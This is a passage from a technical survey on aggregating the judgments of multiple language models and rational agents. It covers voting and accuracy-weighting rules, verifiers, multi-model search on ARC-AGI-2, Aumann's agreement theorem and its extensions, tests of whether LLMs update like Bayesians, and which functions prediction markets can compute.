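Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule on language models, and compared it with four others: majority voting, two forms of confidence weighting, and a rule that weights votes by their predicted popularity. They took 25 samples from each of five open models on yes/no questions about general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No rule was consistently better than the others or than a single sample. Weighting votes by confidence raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on general facts from 80% to 84%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on expert questions from 25% to 17%. On future events, every rule did about as well as a coin toss.

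The surprisingly popular rule did especially badly on expert questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain that the rule needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the majority will be wrong, and groups of language models rarely contain one. The models were good at predicting what other models would answer, but poor at recognising when that answer was wrong.

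The expert questions were an unusual test, though, because there were only 35 of them and the exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. With yes/no questions, this tends to leave those to which models usually give the wrong answer.

Another result is puzzling. On common-sense questions, gpt-oss-120b's average sample was right 65% of the time, but the majority answer was right only 41% of the time. If both figures are correct, the right answer must have received at least 40% of the samples, on average, on the questions where the majority was wrong, so many of those votes must have been close. Yet across the whole study, changing the temperature altered the leading answer in only 2.9% of cases. Some of the apparent harm from voting might therefore come from how the test was run or scored.

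### Learning whom to trust without an answer key

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree with each other across thousands of questions, instead of asking models to predict each other's answers.

Suppose three models answer yes/no questions with independent errors and accuracies $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, all above one half. Models $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $g_{ij}$ satisfies

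$$2g_{ij}-1=(2x_i-1)(2x_j-1).$$

If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

$$(2x_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,$$

so model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. Nobody needed to know a single correct answer.

Ai and colleagues prove that when the models are independent and their accuracies are known, the best rule for questions with $K$ options weights each model's vote by $\log\frac{(K-1)x}{1-x}$, where $x$ is the model's accuracy. With two options, this is the weighting Turkmen and colleagues use. With four, a model that is right 25% of the time gets no weight, since it does no better than guessing.

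This method can overestimate the accuracy of models that share errors. Suppose models 2 and 3 are identical copies with 70% accuracy, and model 1 is independent and has 90% accuracy. The copies always agree, and model 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The method then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and model 1's at only 66%. Real models aren't identical, but their correlated errors bias the estimates in the same direction.

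Ai and colleagues also explain why the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a majority vote in a small group of models. In a group of four answering yes/no questions, suppose two models are always right and two guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The rule then picks the guessers' answer, because their agreement is less expected than that of the accurate models, which always agree. Ai and colleagues' alternative, *inverse surprising popularity*, calculates the expected votes as if every model had given an answer other than the one it gave. This turns the penalty for expected agreement into a bonus, so the accurate pair wins. But a pair that always makes the same mistakes would also get the bonus.

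They tested their methods on GPT-4o and three smaller models from other companies. The table shows the results for votes weighted by estimated accuracy.

| Task | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which response people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

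The weights and inverse surprising popularity both beat the majority vote in all three tasks, though inverse surprising popularity did so by slightly less on the first two. On exam questions where at least two of the four models had picked the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. The right answer had at most two votes on these questions, so the gain probably came from breaking ties in favour of the more reliable pair, not from choosing answers with fewer votes. The weights didn't beat the best single model on the exam as a whole, though identifying that model would have required the answer key.

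These results don't contradict those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. With at most 100 questions per test, their confidence intervals often extended about nine points on each side, so they could not have detected a one-point gain. The methods also measure different things. Ai and colleagues' weights mostly identify which models are generally reliable, and a generally reliable model can still be wrong on a particular question.

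### What a verifier adds

Selection is much easier with a *verifier*, a check that is independent of the models. A proof checker can confirm a valid proof even if 99 of 100 attempts failed, and a good test suite can do nearly the same for a program. A perfect verifier finds a right answer whenever the pool contains one, so no selection rule can do better.

A verifier also makes extra attempts more useful. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one correct answer, although a majority vote would almost certainly fail. The all-wrong rate therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the models, and Chen's figures would probably fall if each model had many tries. But a verifier can't help if the right answer never appears. On the easier of two mathematics benchmarks tested by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, when a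 model's most common answer was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of the model's wrong responses.

A second language model that scores answers can share the first model's mistakes, so it isn't a verifier in this sense. Process reward models, for example, are trained to score reasoning. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues) notes that a plain majority vote sometimes does better than selecting the answer with the best score from such a model.

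### Answers that no member gave

An ensemble can beat the limit for selection rules if it builds a new answer. Suppose a program has two bugs, and each of two models fixes a different one. Both programs still fail the tests, so no selection rule can succeed, but merging the two fixes produces a program that works.

A search can do something similar by letting one model build on another's attempt. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that repeatedly chooses between writing a new answer and improving an existing one. It scores each attempt, for example by the share of tests that a program passes, and uses the scores to estimate how promising each option is. It then draws a random value from each estimate and follows the highest, so it mostly pursues options that have scored well but still tries uncertain ones. In coding and machine learning tasks, this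 search did better than repeated sampling from the same model with the same compute.

The version for several models also chooses which model writes the next attempt. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a 2025 test on 120 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models wrote the rule as a Python program, and the search scored each program by how many example pairs it reproduced. Each method could make up to 250 model calls.

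| Method | Tasks with at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, repeated sampling | 23% |
| o4-mini, tree search | 27.5% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, tree search | over 30% |

In one task that no model solved alone, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it as a hint to write correct ones. Choosing among the models' separate answers would have failed on this task, so the search did more than pick the right model. But one of them might have solved it with more attempts, or with a different wrong program as a hint, so the result doesn't show that the task needed several models.

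In these percentages, a task counts as solved if any of the 250 attempts was correct. When Sakana AI allowed only two final answers per task, chosen by a simple rule based on the scores, the three-model search solved 19.2% of tasks. Checking programs against the examples was an imperfect test, since a program can reproduce all of them and still get the new grid wrong.

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a score of 72.9% for a later ensemble that Johan Land built from different models. Single models also improved over this period, so the higher score doesn't show how much combining models contributed.

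Sakana AI's 2026 system Fugu-Ultra uses a trained language model to plan how other models work together. This planner splits a task into up to five steps, assigns a model to each and decides which earlier results that model may see. The company found that without this restriction, the other models all followed the first one's approach, which made their work redundant. Fugu-Ultra scored higher than the best of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and scored lower on three. Its largest gains were in programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, it scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

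### The same computation for one model

An ensemble usually makes more calls than a single model, and extra calls can help a single model too, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount of computation.

Whether mixing models helps depends on where each one fails. Suppose a verifier checks each of 20 attempts at a problem. If model A solves the problem in 10% of attempts and model B in 2%, A alone succeeds 88% of the time, while ten attempts from each succeed 72% of the time. But if A never solves the problem and B does so in 10% of attempts, A alone always fails and the mixture succeeds 65% of the time. Mixing therefore lowers the success rate on problems that A can eventually solve and raises it on those where A's chance is close to zero.

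The tree search on ARC-AGI-2 passes a rough version of this test. With 250 calls each, the three-model search solved at least four more of the 120 tasks than the search using o4-mini alone. The difference is small, and the two searches may have used different amounts of computation, because one model may use far more than another to write an answer.

Without a verifier, the quality of the models matters more. Chen compared a mixture of six models of similar accuracy with repeated samples from the single best one. With three answers each, the mixture scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The single model's samples had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between the different models. On MATH-500, the mixture's advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen also tested all 455 possible groups of three from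 15 models, regardless of quality. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on the hard questions and 2 points below on the easier ones.

In its main benchmark results, Sakana AI doesn't compare Fugu-Ultra with a single model given the same total computation. The closest comparison is a test, repeated three times, in which each system could run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs of either system, and Fugu-Ultra may still have used more computation to plan each experiment.

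## Agreement, common priors and when agreement means accuracy

Votes, averages and selection rules use answers that the members gave separately. If members can talk, they can also treat each other's answers as evidence. For example, if Alice says she is 90% sure of something, Bob can consider what she might have seen to make her so sure and revise his own probability.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a famous theorem about where this can lead. It has three premises:

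- Alice and Bob have a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have received.
- Each of them updates on that evidence by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

The conclusion is that the two probabilities must be equal, even if Alice and Bob based them on quite different evidence.

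### A proof with four states

Aumann gives an example that shows how much the third premise matters. The world has four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Alice learns whether the true state is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is state 4. The event they care about happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1.

Alice has narrowed the state down to 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Bob has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet they disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the probabilities aren't common knowledge. Bob can't rule out state 3. In that state, Alice couldn't rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of the event, so she wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

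For a probability to be common knowledge, it has to be the same in every state that such a chain of "for all she knows, for all he knows" can reach. Here the chain runs from 1 through 2 and 3 to 4, so it reaches every state. Now average each person's probability over those states. The result has to be the overall probability of the event, which is 1/2. Alice's is 1/2 everywhere. Bob's is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, and

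$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac13+\tfrac14\times1=\tfrac12.$$

If Bob's probability were the same in all four states, it would have to be 1/2 as well, and he would agree with Alice.

The general proof uses the same calculation. Let $P$ be the set of states that the chain can reach and $A$ the event. Alice's evidence divides $P$ into cells $P_1, P_2,\dots$, and if her probability is common knowledge, it has the same value $q$ in every cell. Then $p(A\cap P_j)=q\,p(P_j)$ for each cell, and adding these up gives $p(A\cap P)=q\,p(P)$. So $q$ is the probability of $A$ given $P$. Bob's evidence divides $P$ into different cells, but $p$ is also his prior, so the same calculation shows that his probability is also $q$.

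### How a conversation gets there

Aumann's theorem applies once two people's probabilities are common knowledge, but it does not show that conversation will make them so. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) builds on a result the two proved in 1982. If there are finitely many states and two people take turns announcing their current probabilities, they reach agreement after finitely many announcements. Each announcement either rules out some state or gives the listener no new information. Because only finitely many states can be ruled out, the announcements eventually stop adding information. The probabilities are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies.

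In the four-state example, Alice begins by saying 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, since she would say it in any state. He says 1/3, which rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Alice would now know that the event hadn't happened and would say 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Bob learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 too.

Two people can also announce the same number well before they are finished. The next example is a small version of one by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. A table contains 80 equally likely cases. Alice learns the true case's row, and Bob learns its column.

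| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | none | 24 no |
| Row 2 | none | 3 yes | 9 no |
| Row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | none |

Suppose the true case is in row 1 and column 1.

1. Alice says 25%. She would say this in any row, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob also says 25%. In column 2 he would have said 100% and in column 3 he would have said 0%, so Alice now knows that he saw column 1.
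3. Alice knows both the row and the column, and says 75%.
4. In row 3 she would have said 0%, so Bob knows she saw row 1. He says 75%.

Anyone who stopped them after two announcements would have recorded a consensus at 25%. With more rows and columns, they could repeat 25% any number of times before jumping to 75%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of announcements, however erratic, could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree.

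A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads and one tail. If neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, they may need several rounds to work out how much weight to give each number.

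### How long agreement takes

If Alice and Bob each know a great deal, the conversation might seem likely to take forever. In 2005 Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that it need not. Suppose they are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, and they will settle for being within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

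announcements are enough. To agree within 0.25 with probability 75%, they need at most 64. To agree within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most 1,000.

The proof is short. Let $a$ be the estimate Alice has just announced, and $b$ Bob's estimate after hearing it. Bob now knows everything that $a$ reveals and has his own evidence too, so over all the occasions on which Alice would say $a$, his estimate averages out to $a$. It follows that

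$$E[b^2]=E[a^2]+E[(b-a)^2].$$

If the two still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the last term is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each announcement raises the average squared estimate by more than that amount. This average can't exceed 1, because estimates lie between 0 and 1, so rises this large must stop within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ steps.

However much Alice and Bob know, their estimates must stay between 0 and 1, and this argument depends only on how far those estimates can still move. By contrast, computing a typical function of two $n$-bit inputs to within 0.1 would require them to exchange a number of bits proportional to $n$.

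The messages can be as short as two bits. Aaronson imagines a bystander, Charlie, who hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob need only say whether their estimates are well above, well below or close to Charlie's. The number of messages is still proportional to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, with a larger constant.

Reaching agreement takes much more computation than communication. Aaronson also gives a procedure that lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate this conversation convincingly. Its running time doesn't depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and Aaronson says it isn't practical.

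These conversations are also very unlike real arguments. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice, after hearing this, says 90%. Aaronson points out that she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 15%. If she thought his reply would lower her own estimate, she should have lowered it already.

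### When agreement is accurate

Aaronson's bound applies to reaching agreement, but people can agree without learning anything from each other. In the two-coin example, Alice and Bob both say 50%, and this is common knowledge from the start, so neither has a reason to change their estimate and they never get closer to the pooled answer.

A small change in the probabilities can remove this failure. A review of the 1982 result, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describes two people who each roll a die in private and want to know whether the dice match. With fair dice, both say 1/6 and learn nothing. With slightly unfair dice, where the six faces have probabilities from 16.4% to 17.0%, each person's probability of a match depends on the face they rolled, so announcing "17.0%" reveals a six. But this works only if both people calculate exactly and report every decimal place. If they round to the nearest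 whole percent, most of the information is lost.

Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition under which agreement guarantees accuracy without relying on such codes. Their condition, *rectangle substitutes*, makes precise the idea that evidence has diminishing returns. At any point in a conversation, what Alice and Bob have said leaves a set $S$ of signals that she might have and a set $T$ that he might have. Together these form a "rectangle" $S\times T$. Let $\sigma$ be Alice's actual signal and $\tau$ Bob's, and let $V$ be the expected squared error of the best estimate of $Y$ from given information, averaged over that rectangle. The condition is that for every possible $S$ and $T$,

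$$V(S,\tau)-V(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;V(S,T)-V(\sigma,T).$$

The left side measures how much Alice's signal helps someone who already knows Bob's. The right side measures how much it helps Charlie, who knows only the rectangle. With the two coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the rectangle substitutes condition holds and Alice and Bob nearly agree after a conversation, both are close to the pooled answer. Their disagreement and their distance from the pooled answer are both averaged over all the signals they might have received. If $a$ and $b$ are their estimates and $\tfrac14E[(a-b)^2]\le\varepsilon$, then the expected squared distance of each estimate from the pooled answer is at most $10\varepsilon^{1/3}$.

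To see why, suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into short intervals and Bob is told which one contains Alice's estimate. This barely changes his own estimate, because he nearly agrees with her and could usually have guessed the interval. Charlie, who also knows the interval, would gain very little from learning the rest of Alice's signal, because he already knows her estimate almost exactly. Under rectangle substitutes, Bob can gain no more from it than Charlie does. Learning everything Alice knows would therefore not change Bob's estimate much, so it must already be near the pooled answer.

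The guarantee is numerically weak. Alice and Bob would have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points to guarantee that they are typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled answer. The theorem is better read as showing that agreement and accuracy are linked than as predicting how accurate a real pair would be.

Frongillo and colleagues call the condition quite strong, since it has to hold on every rectangle. They soften it by proving that if it fails by an average of at most $\delta$, the bound on the error grows only by $\delta$. But ordinary evidence can violate it. Suppose that each of the two disease tests in Neyman's example catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people, with independent errors. One positive result barely matters, but a second makes a real difference. The second test reduces expected squared error about eight times as much as the first, so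 the tests are complements. Rectangle substitutes is therefore sufficient for accuracy but not necessary. Alice and Bob would still succeed here if each had one result, because stating their probabilities would reveal the results.

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) prove that rectangle substitutes holds only for problems where Alice and Bob could reach a good decision by exchanging a fixed number of bits, however much evidence there is. This assumes they can say anything, not only state their beliefs.

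Outside those problems, stating beliefs can be a very poor way to communicate. Bedaywi and colleagues construct cases in which Alice and Bob agree immediately on the best action, yet the action earns only $2^{-k/2}$ on a scale that goes up to 1, where $k$ is the number of bits the best conversation would take. For $k=10$, that is about 0.03. They also give an efficient method for designing better conversations, whose length grows steeply with $k$ but does not depend on the amount of evidence.

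### Where priors come from

Most objections to Aumann's theorem concern its assumption of a common prior. Aumann took this assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, every honest disagreement comes from a difference in evidence, so talking can resolve it.

"Are Disagreements Honest?", an essay by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, takes the point further. According to Econlib's summary, they argue that another person's opinion is a strong enough summary of everything that person knows to remove any disagreement caused by different information. Aaronson recounts their argument about where different priors could come from. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, they had the same prior before they met those teachers, so the teachers are just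 more evidence. Tracing the differences back far enough leaves only those present at conception. But if you would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, it's hard to justify trusting the one you have.

Hanson turned this into a theorem in 2006. He modelled people who have beliefs about where their priors came from, and showed that if they agree closely enough about those origins, they must have the same priors. A person can keep an unusual prior only if they believe the process that produced it was specially connected to the truth.

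Stephen Morris argued against the common prior assumption in 1995, on the grounds that rationality governs how people revise their probabilities but not which probabilities they start with. He added that economists already accept that rational people can have different tastes. In 1998 Faruk Gul raised a more technical objection. A prior is supposed to describe what people believed before they had any information, but in Aumann's models the states of the world include people's beliefs, and the earlier stage at which everybody shared a prior never took place. Gul concluded that we can't defend the common prior by asking what people would have believed at that stage.

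Shared experience doesn't always remove differences in belief. Two people who start with different ideas about how to interpret a kind of evidence may still disagree after seeing the same infinite sequence of it.

People who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, so Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against common priors. He didn't think this was conclusive, because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Geanakoplos (1989) found the exact condition under which the theorem holds despite such errors: people never rule out the true state, and their mistakes balance out in a particular sense.

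The critics seem to have the stronger case about whether real people share priors. Hanson's argument shows that a person with an unusual prior has to explain it, but not that people actually share priors. For pooling knowledge, it matters more what goes wrong when priors differ.

Suppose Alice starts at 20% and finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, which brings her to 50%. Bob starts at 50% and finds independent evidence that doubles the odds, which brings him to 67%. When Alice announces 50%, Bob assumes that she also started at 50% and concludes that she has found nothing. He stays at 67% and doesn't use her strong evidence.

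If Bob knows Alice's prior, he can recover her factor of 4 and move to 89%. Likewise, if Alice knows Bob's prior, she can recover his factor of 2 and move to 67%. They have now pooled all their evidence and still disagree, whereas the two-coin pair agreed without pooling any. Alice and Bob have to know each other's priors to learn from each other's probabilities, but the priors don't have to match.

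*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how many rounds a group needs to find a common prior when it doesn't begin with one. Its procedure finds a single prior that would explain everybody's stated beliefs, if one exists. But the number of rounds grows with the number of possible states, so the group loses the main advantage of Aaronson's bound, which doesn't depend on the number of states.

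A common prior that is wrong would be worse than different priors. Aaronson calculates the probability of $1-\delta$ from the prior itself, so strictly it means that Alice and Bob *expect* to agree. He says it seems difficult to prove anything if the prior gives the true state almost no chance. Alice and Bob would not notice the error from their conversation, because each would find the other's reasoning sensible.

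### Calibration instead of a common prior

Researchers have since derived the same results from a forecaster's track record. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the event happens on 70% of the days when she says 70%, and likewise for every other probability. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) strengthens this to *conversation calibration*. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient every day, taking turns to state the probability that the patient has a disease, and learn the true diagnosis afterwards. The model is conversation-calibrated if its probabilities are right on average for each combination of what it says and what the doctor has just said. For example, when the doctor says 40% and the model replies 60%, 60% of those patients must have the disease. The doctor has to meet the same standard.

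If both do, then over a long enough run, on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the days, they agree within $\varepsilon$ after at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. This is the same as Aaronson's bound, and the reason is similar. On the days when the doctor predicts 40% and the model predicts 60%, the true rate is 60%, so the model's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by exactly $0.2^2=0.04$. Every disagreement therefore makes the predictions more accurate, and since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements can't go on for long.

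Neither side needs a prior here, let alone the same one. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. The method extends to larger groups, where only one member has to be calibrated with respect to each of the others. An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, so the condition is strictly weaker than what Aumann and Aaronson assumed. However, the members need many past questions, and they have to find out the answers.

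Calibration alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two people who always say 50% about the two coins are perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition that rules out such cases. It compares a large family of prediction rules that use all the evidence with two smaller families that use only Alice's or only Bob's. The *weak learning* condition is that whenever some rule in the large family beats a constant guess, some rule in one of the smaller families also beats it, at least slightly. Alice or Bob can then always make progress. With the coins, the rule "say yes if they differ" is perfect, but no rule that uses a single coin beats 50%, so the condition fails for any large family that contains the perfect rule.

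When the condition holds, and each side makes the best use of its own evidence at every stage of the conversation, the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best rule in the large family. Collina and colleagues prove that linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of evidence, satisfy it. This gives a new result about ideal Bayesians as well: whatever their prior, when they agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses everything both of them know. (For the two coins, the best linear rule is to say 50%, so the guarantee is true and useless.)

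This condition is strictly weaker than rectangle substitutes, and an example with a faulty thermometer illustrates the difference. The temperature is equally likely to be 18 or 22 degrees, and the thermometer is equally likely to read 2 degrees too high or 2 too low. Bob sees only the reading, and Alice knows only the error. Suppose the reading is 20 and the error is +2. Bob's best estimate is 20, and so is Alice's, since the error alone gives her no information about the temperature. They would give the same answers if the temperature were 22 and the error −2, so no vote or average of their first answers can distinguish the two cases. But Bob would have said 18 if the reading had been 16, and 22 if it had been 24. So when he says 20, Alice knows the reading is 20, subtracts the error and says 18.

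Alice's evidence is useless alone but useful when combined with Bob's, which violates rectangle substitutes. The example still satisfies weak learning for linear rules, because Bob's reading alone beats a constant guess. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that, even when all the best rules are linear, two separate predictions may not contain enough information to match the best joint prediction, so the members have to talk. Conversation therefore has an advantage over every method of combining one-off answers.

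*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related design that needs less back-and-forth. Each member learns a prediction rule once, and predictions then pass through a network from one member to the next. Ordinary least-squares regression satisfies the conditions required by the paper's analysis.

### A shared prior or shared evidence?

Copies of one language model come as close to a common prior as any reasoners could, but *TRACE* (2026) argues that they only approximate one and that applying Aumann's theorem to debates among models is a modelling assumption. The copies also produce strongly correlated beliefs, so the paper treats their consensus as weak evidence.

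A common prior helps the members of a group learn from one another, while common evidence leaves them less to learn. If two copies of a model read different documents, their similar priors let each copy interpret the other's probability correctly and learn from evidence it hasn't seen. If both read the same documents, they are guaranteed to agree, and their agreement adds no information. An observer who sees only that they agree can't distinguish these cases.

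The members themselves may not be able to either. *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both think there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin doesn't know whether she saw the same flip as he did or a different one. Allowing for both possibilities, his new probability is

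$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.9)^2}{\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.9)^2+\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(0.1)^2}\approx94\%.$$

They settle on 94%, but the pooled answer is 90% if they saw the same flip and about 99% if they saw different flips. They would have learned which answer was correct by saying which flip they saw.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

All of this assumes reasoners who update correctly, or at least calibrated ones. Researchers have tested language models against that standard in several ways.

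The most basic test of a model's probabilities is whether they are consistent with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) checks this using *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives two events probabilities of 60% and 50% when exactly one of them must happen, it should be willing to pay 0.60 and 0.50 for tickets that each pay 1 if their event happens. It would then spend 1.10 to get back exactly 1. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events, both in separate chats and within one chat, and looked for such contradictions.

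They then tested how models respond to evidence by having them guess an animal in a game of twenty questions and classify made-up proteins from the results of experiments. Random numbers governed how the proteins behaved, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and the researchers could compare each model's probabilities with the correct ones. Without extended reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern models that reasoned before answering calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler version and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of data. When they could also write and run code, their probabilities were close to correct even where no exact formula exists.

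Another test uses the principle behind Aaronson's quantum computer example, that a reasoner shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own next revision. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. Suppose a model's forecasts of 70% rise to 75% on average after it thinks for longer, while its forecasts of 30% fall to 25%. The revisions are then predictable from the starting forecasts, which means the model is treating its existing opinion as new evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the change, and calls the pattern belief entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same principle to how a model's beliefs shift as it reads its own output. It cites 2024 work by Falck and colleagues, who found that the language models of the time violated the property in simple statistical experiments.

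*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all trained only on raw text. The larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Together with Filbry and colleagues' results, this suggests that faulty arithmetic is becoming a smaller obstacle, at least for models that can reason before answering.

But good updating doesn't make a common prior correct, and agreement requires more than good updating. Filbry and colleagues gave the models the evidence itself, such as the result of an experiment. In the kind of conversation Aumann had in mind, a model receives only another model's probability and has to infer what evidence the other might have seen. According to *We Can't Disagree Forever*, people who move towards each other without making that inference are negotiating a compromise, and the theorems don't apply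 to them. If two models at 60% and 80% meet at 70%, they may simply have averaged their probabilities.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compares three kinds of message that language models can send each other when they work together: a preferred action, a raw probability, and a probability that the researchers corrected for use in a conversation. The correction matters because the weight a model should give another model's "80%" depends on how often that other model is right when it reports 80%. When people can't work out the reasons for each other's numbers, *We Can't Disagree Forever* recommends that they share their observations and analysis directly. Language models can do this too, since they can exchange whole documents as easily as percentages.

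## Which functions a market can compute

Traders in a prediction market see only a price, not each other's probabilities or reasons. The price is a single number that reflects everybody's evidence, and it is enough for them to work out the right answer to some questions but not others.

Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2004), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, found exactly where the boundary lies in a simple model:

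- Each of $n$ traders privately observes one bit, which is either 0 or 1.
- All traders start from the same prior over the possible combinations of bits.
- An asset pays $1 if a known function $f$ of the bits equals 1, and nothing otherwise.
- In each round, every trader bids the asset's expected value given what that trader knows. The market announces the average bid as the price, and the traders update by Bayes' rule before they bid again.

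The bits together determine what the asset pays, so if the price settles anywhere other than 0 or 1, the traders have failed to pool what they know.

### OR and XOR, round by round

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one bit, all four combinations are equally likely, and the asset pays if at least one bit is 1 (the OR function). A trader who holds a 1 knows the asset will pay and bids 1, while a trader who holds a 0 bids 0.50.

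| Bits held | First-round bids | First price | Second price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice holds a 0 and sees a price of 0.75, she can infer that Bob bid 1, so she bids 1 in the next round. If the price is 0.50, both traders learn that neither holds a 1, and both bid 0.

If the asset instead pays when the bits differ, the market is the same as in the two-coin example. Both traders bid 0.50 whichever bit they hold, so the price is 0.50 in every round.

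### Weighted threshold functions

A *weighted threshold function* equals 1 exactly when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a cutoff $c$:

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n\ge c.$$

Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that the price reaches the asset's true value under every prior if and only if $f$ is a weighted threshold function. (The prior must give the actual combination of bits some chance.)

OR is a threshold function with weights of 1 and a cutoff of 1. Raising the cutoff to 2 gives AND, which requires both bits to be 1. Majority votes are also threshold functions, even if some voters count double. XOR is not a threshold function. It equals 0 when both bits are 0, so the cutoff would have to be above 0. It equals 1 when only one bit is 1, so each weight alone would have to reach the cutoff. The two weights together would then exceed the cutoff, but XOR equals 0 when both bits are 1.

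All of the 16 functions of two bits are threshold functions except XOR and its opposite. With more bits, most functions are not threshold functions. Only 104 of the 256 functions of three bits are, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four bits. Real questions aren't drawn at random from all possible functions, so these counts don't measure how often a real question requires a function that isn't a threshold function.

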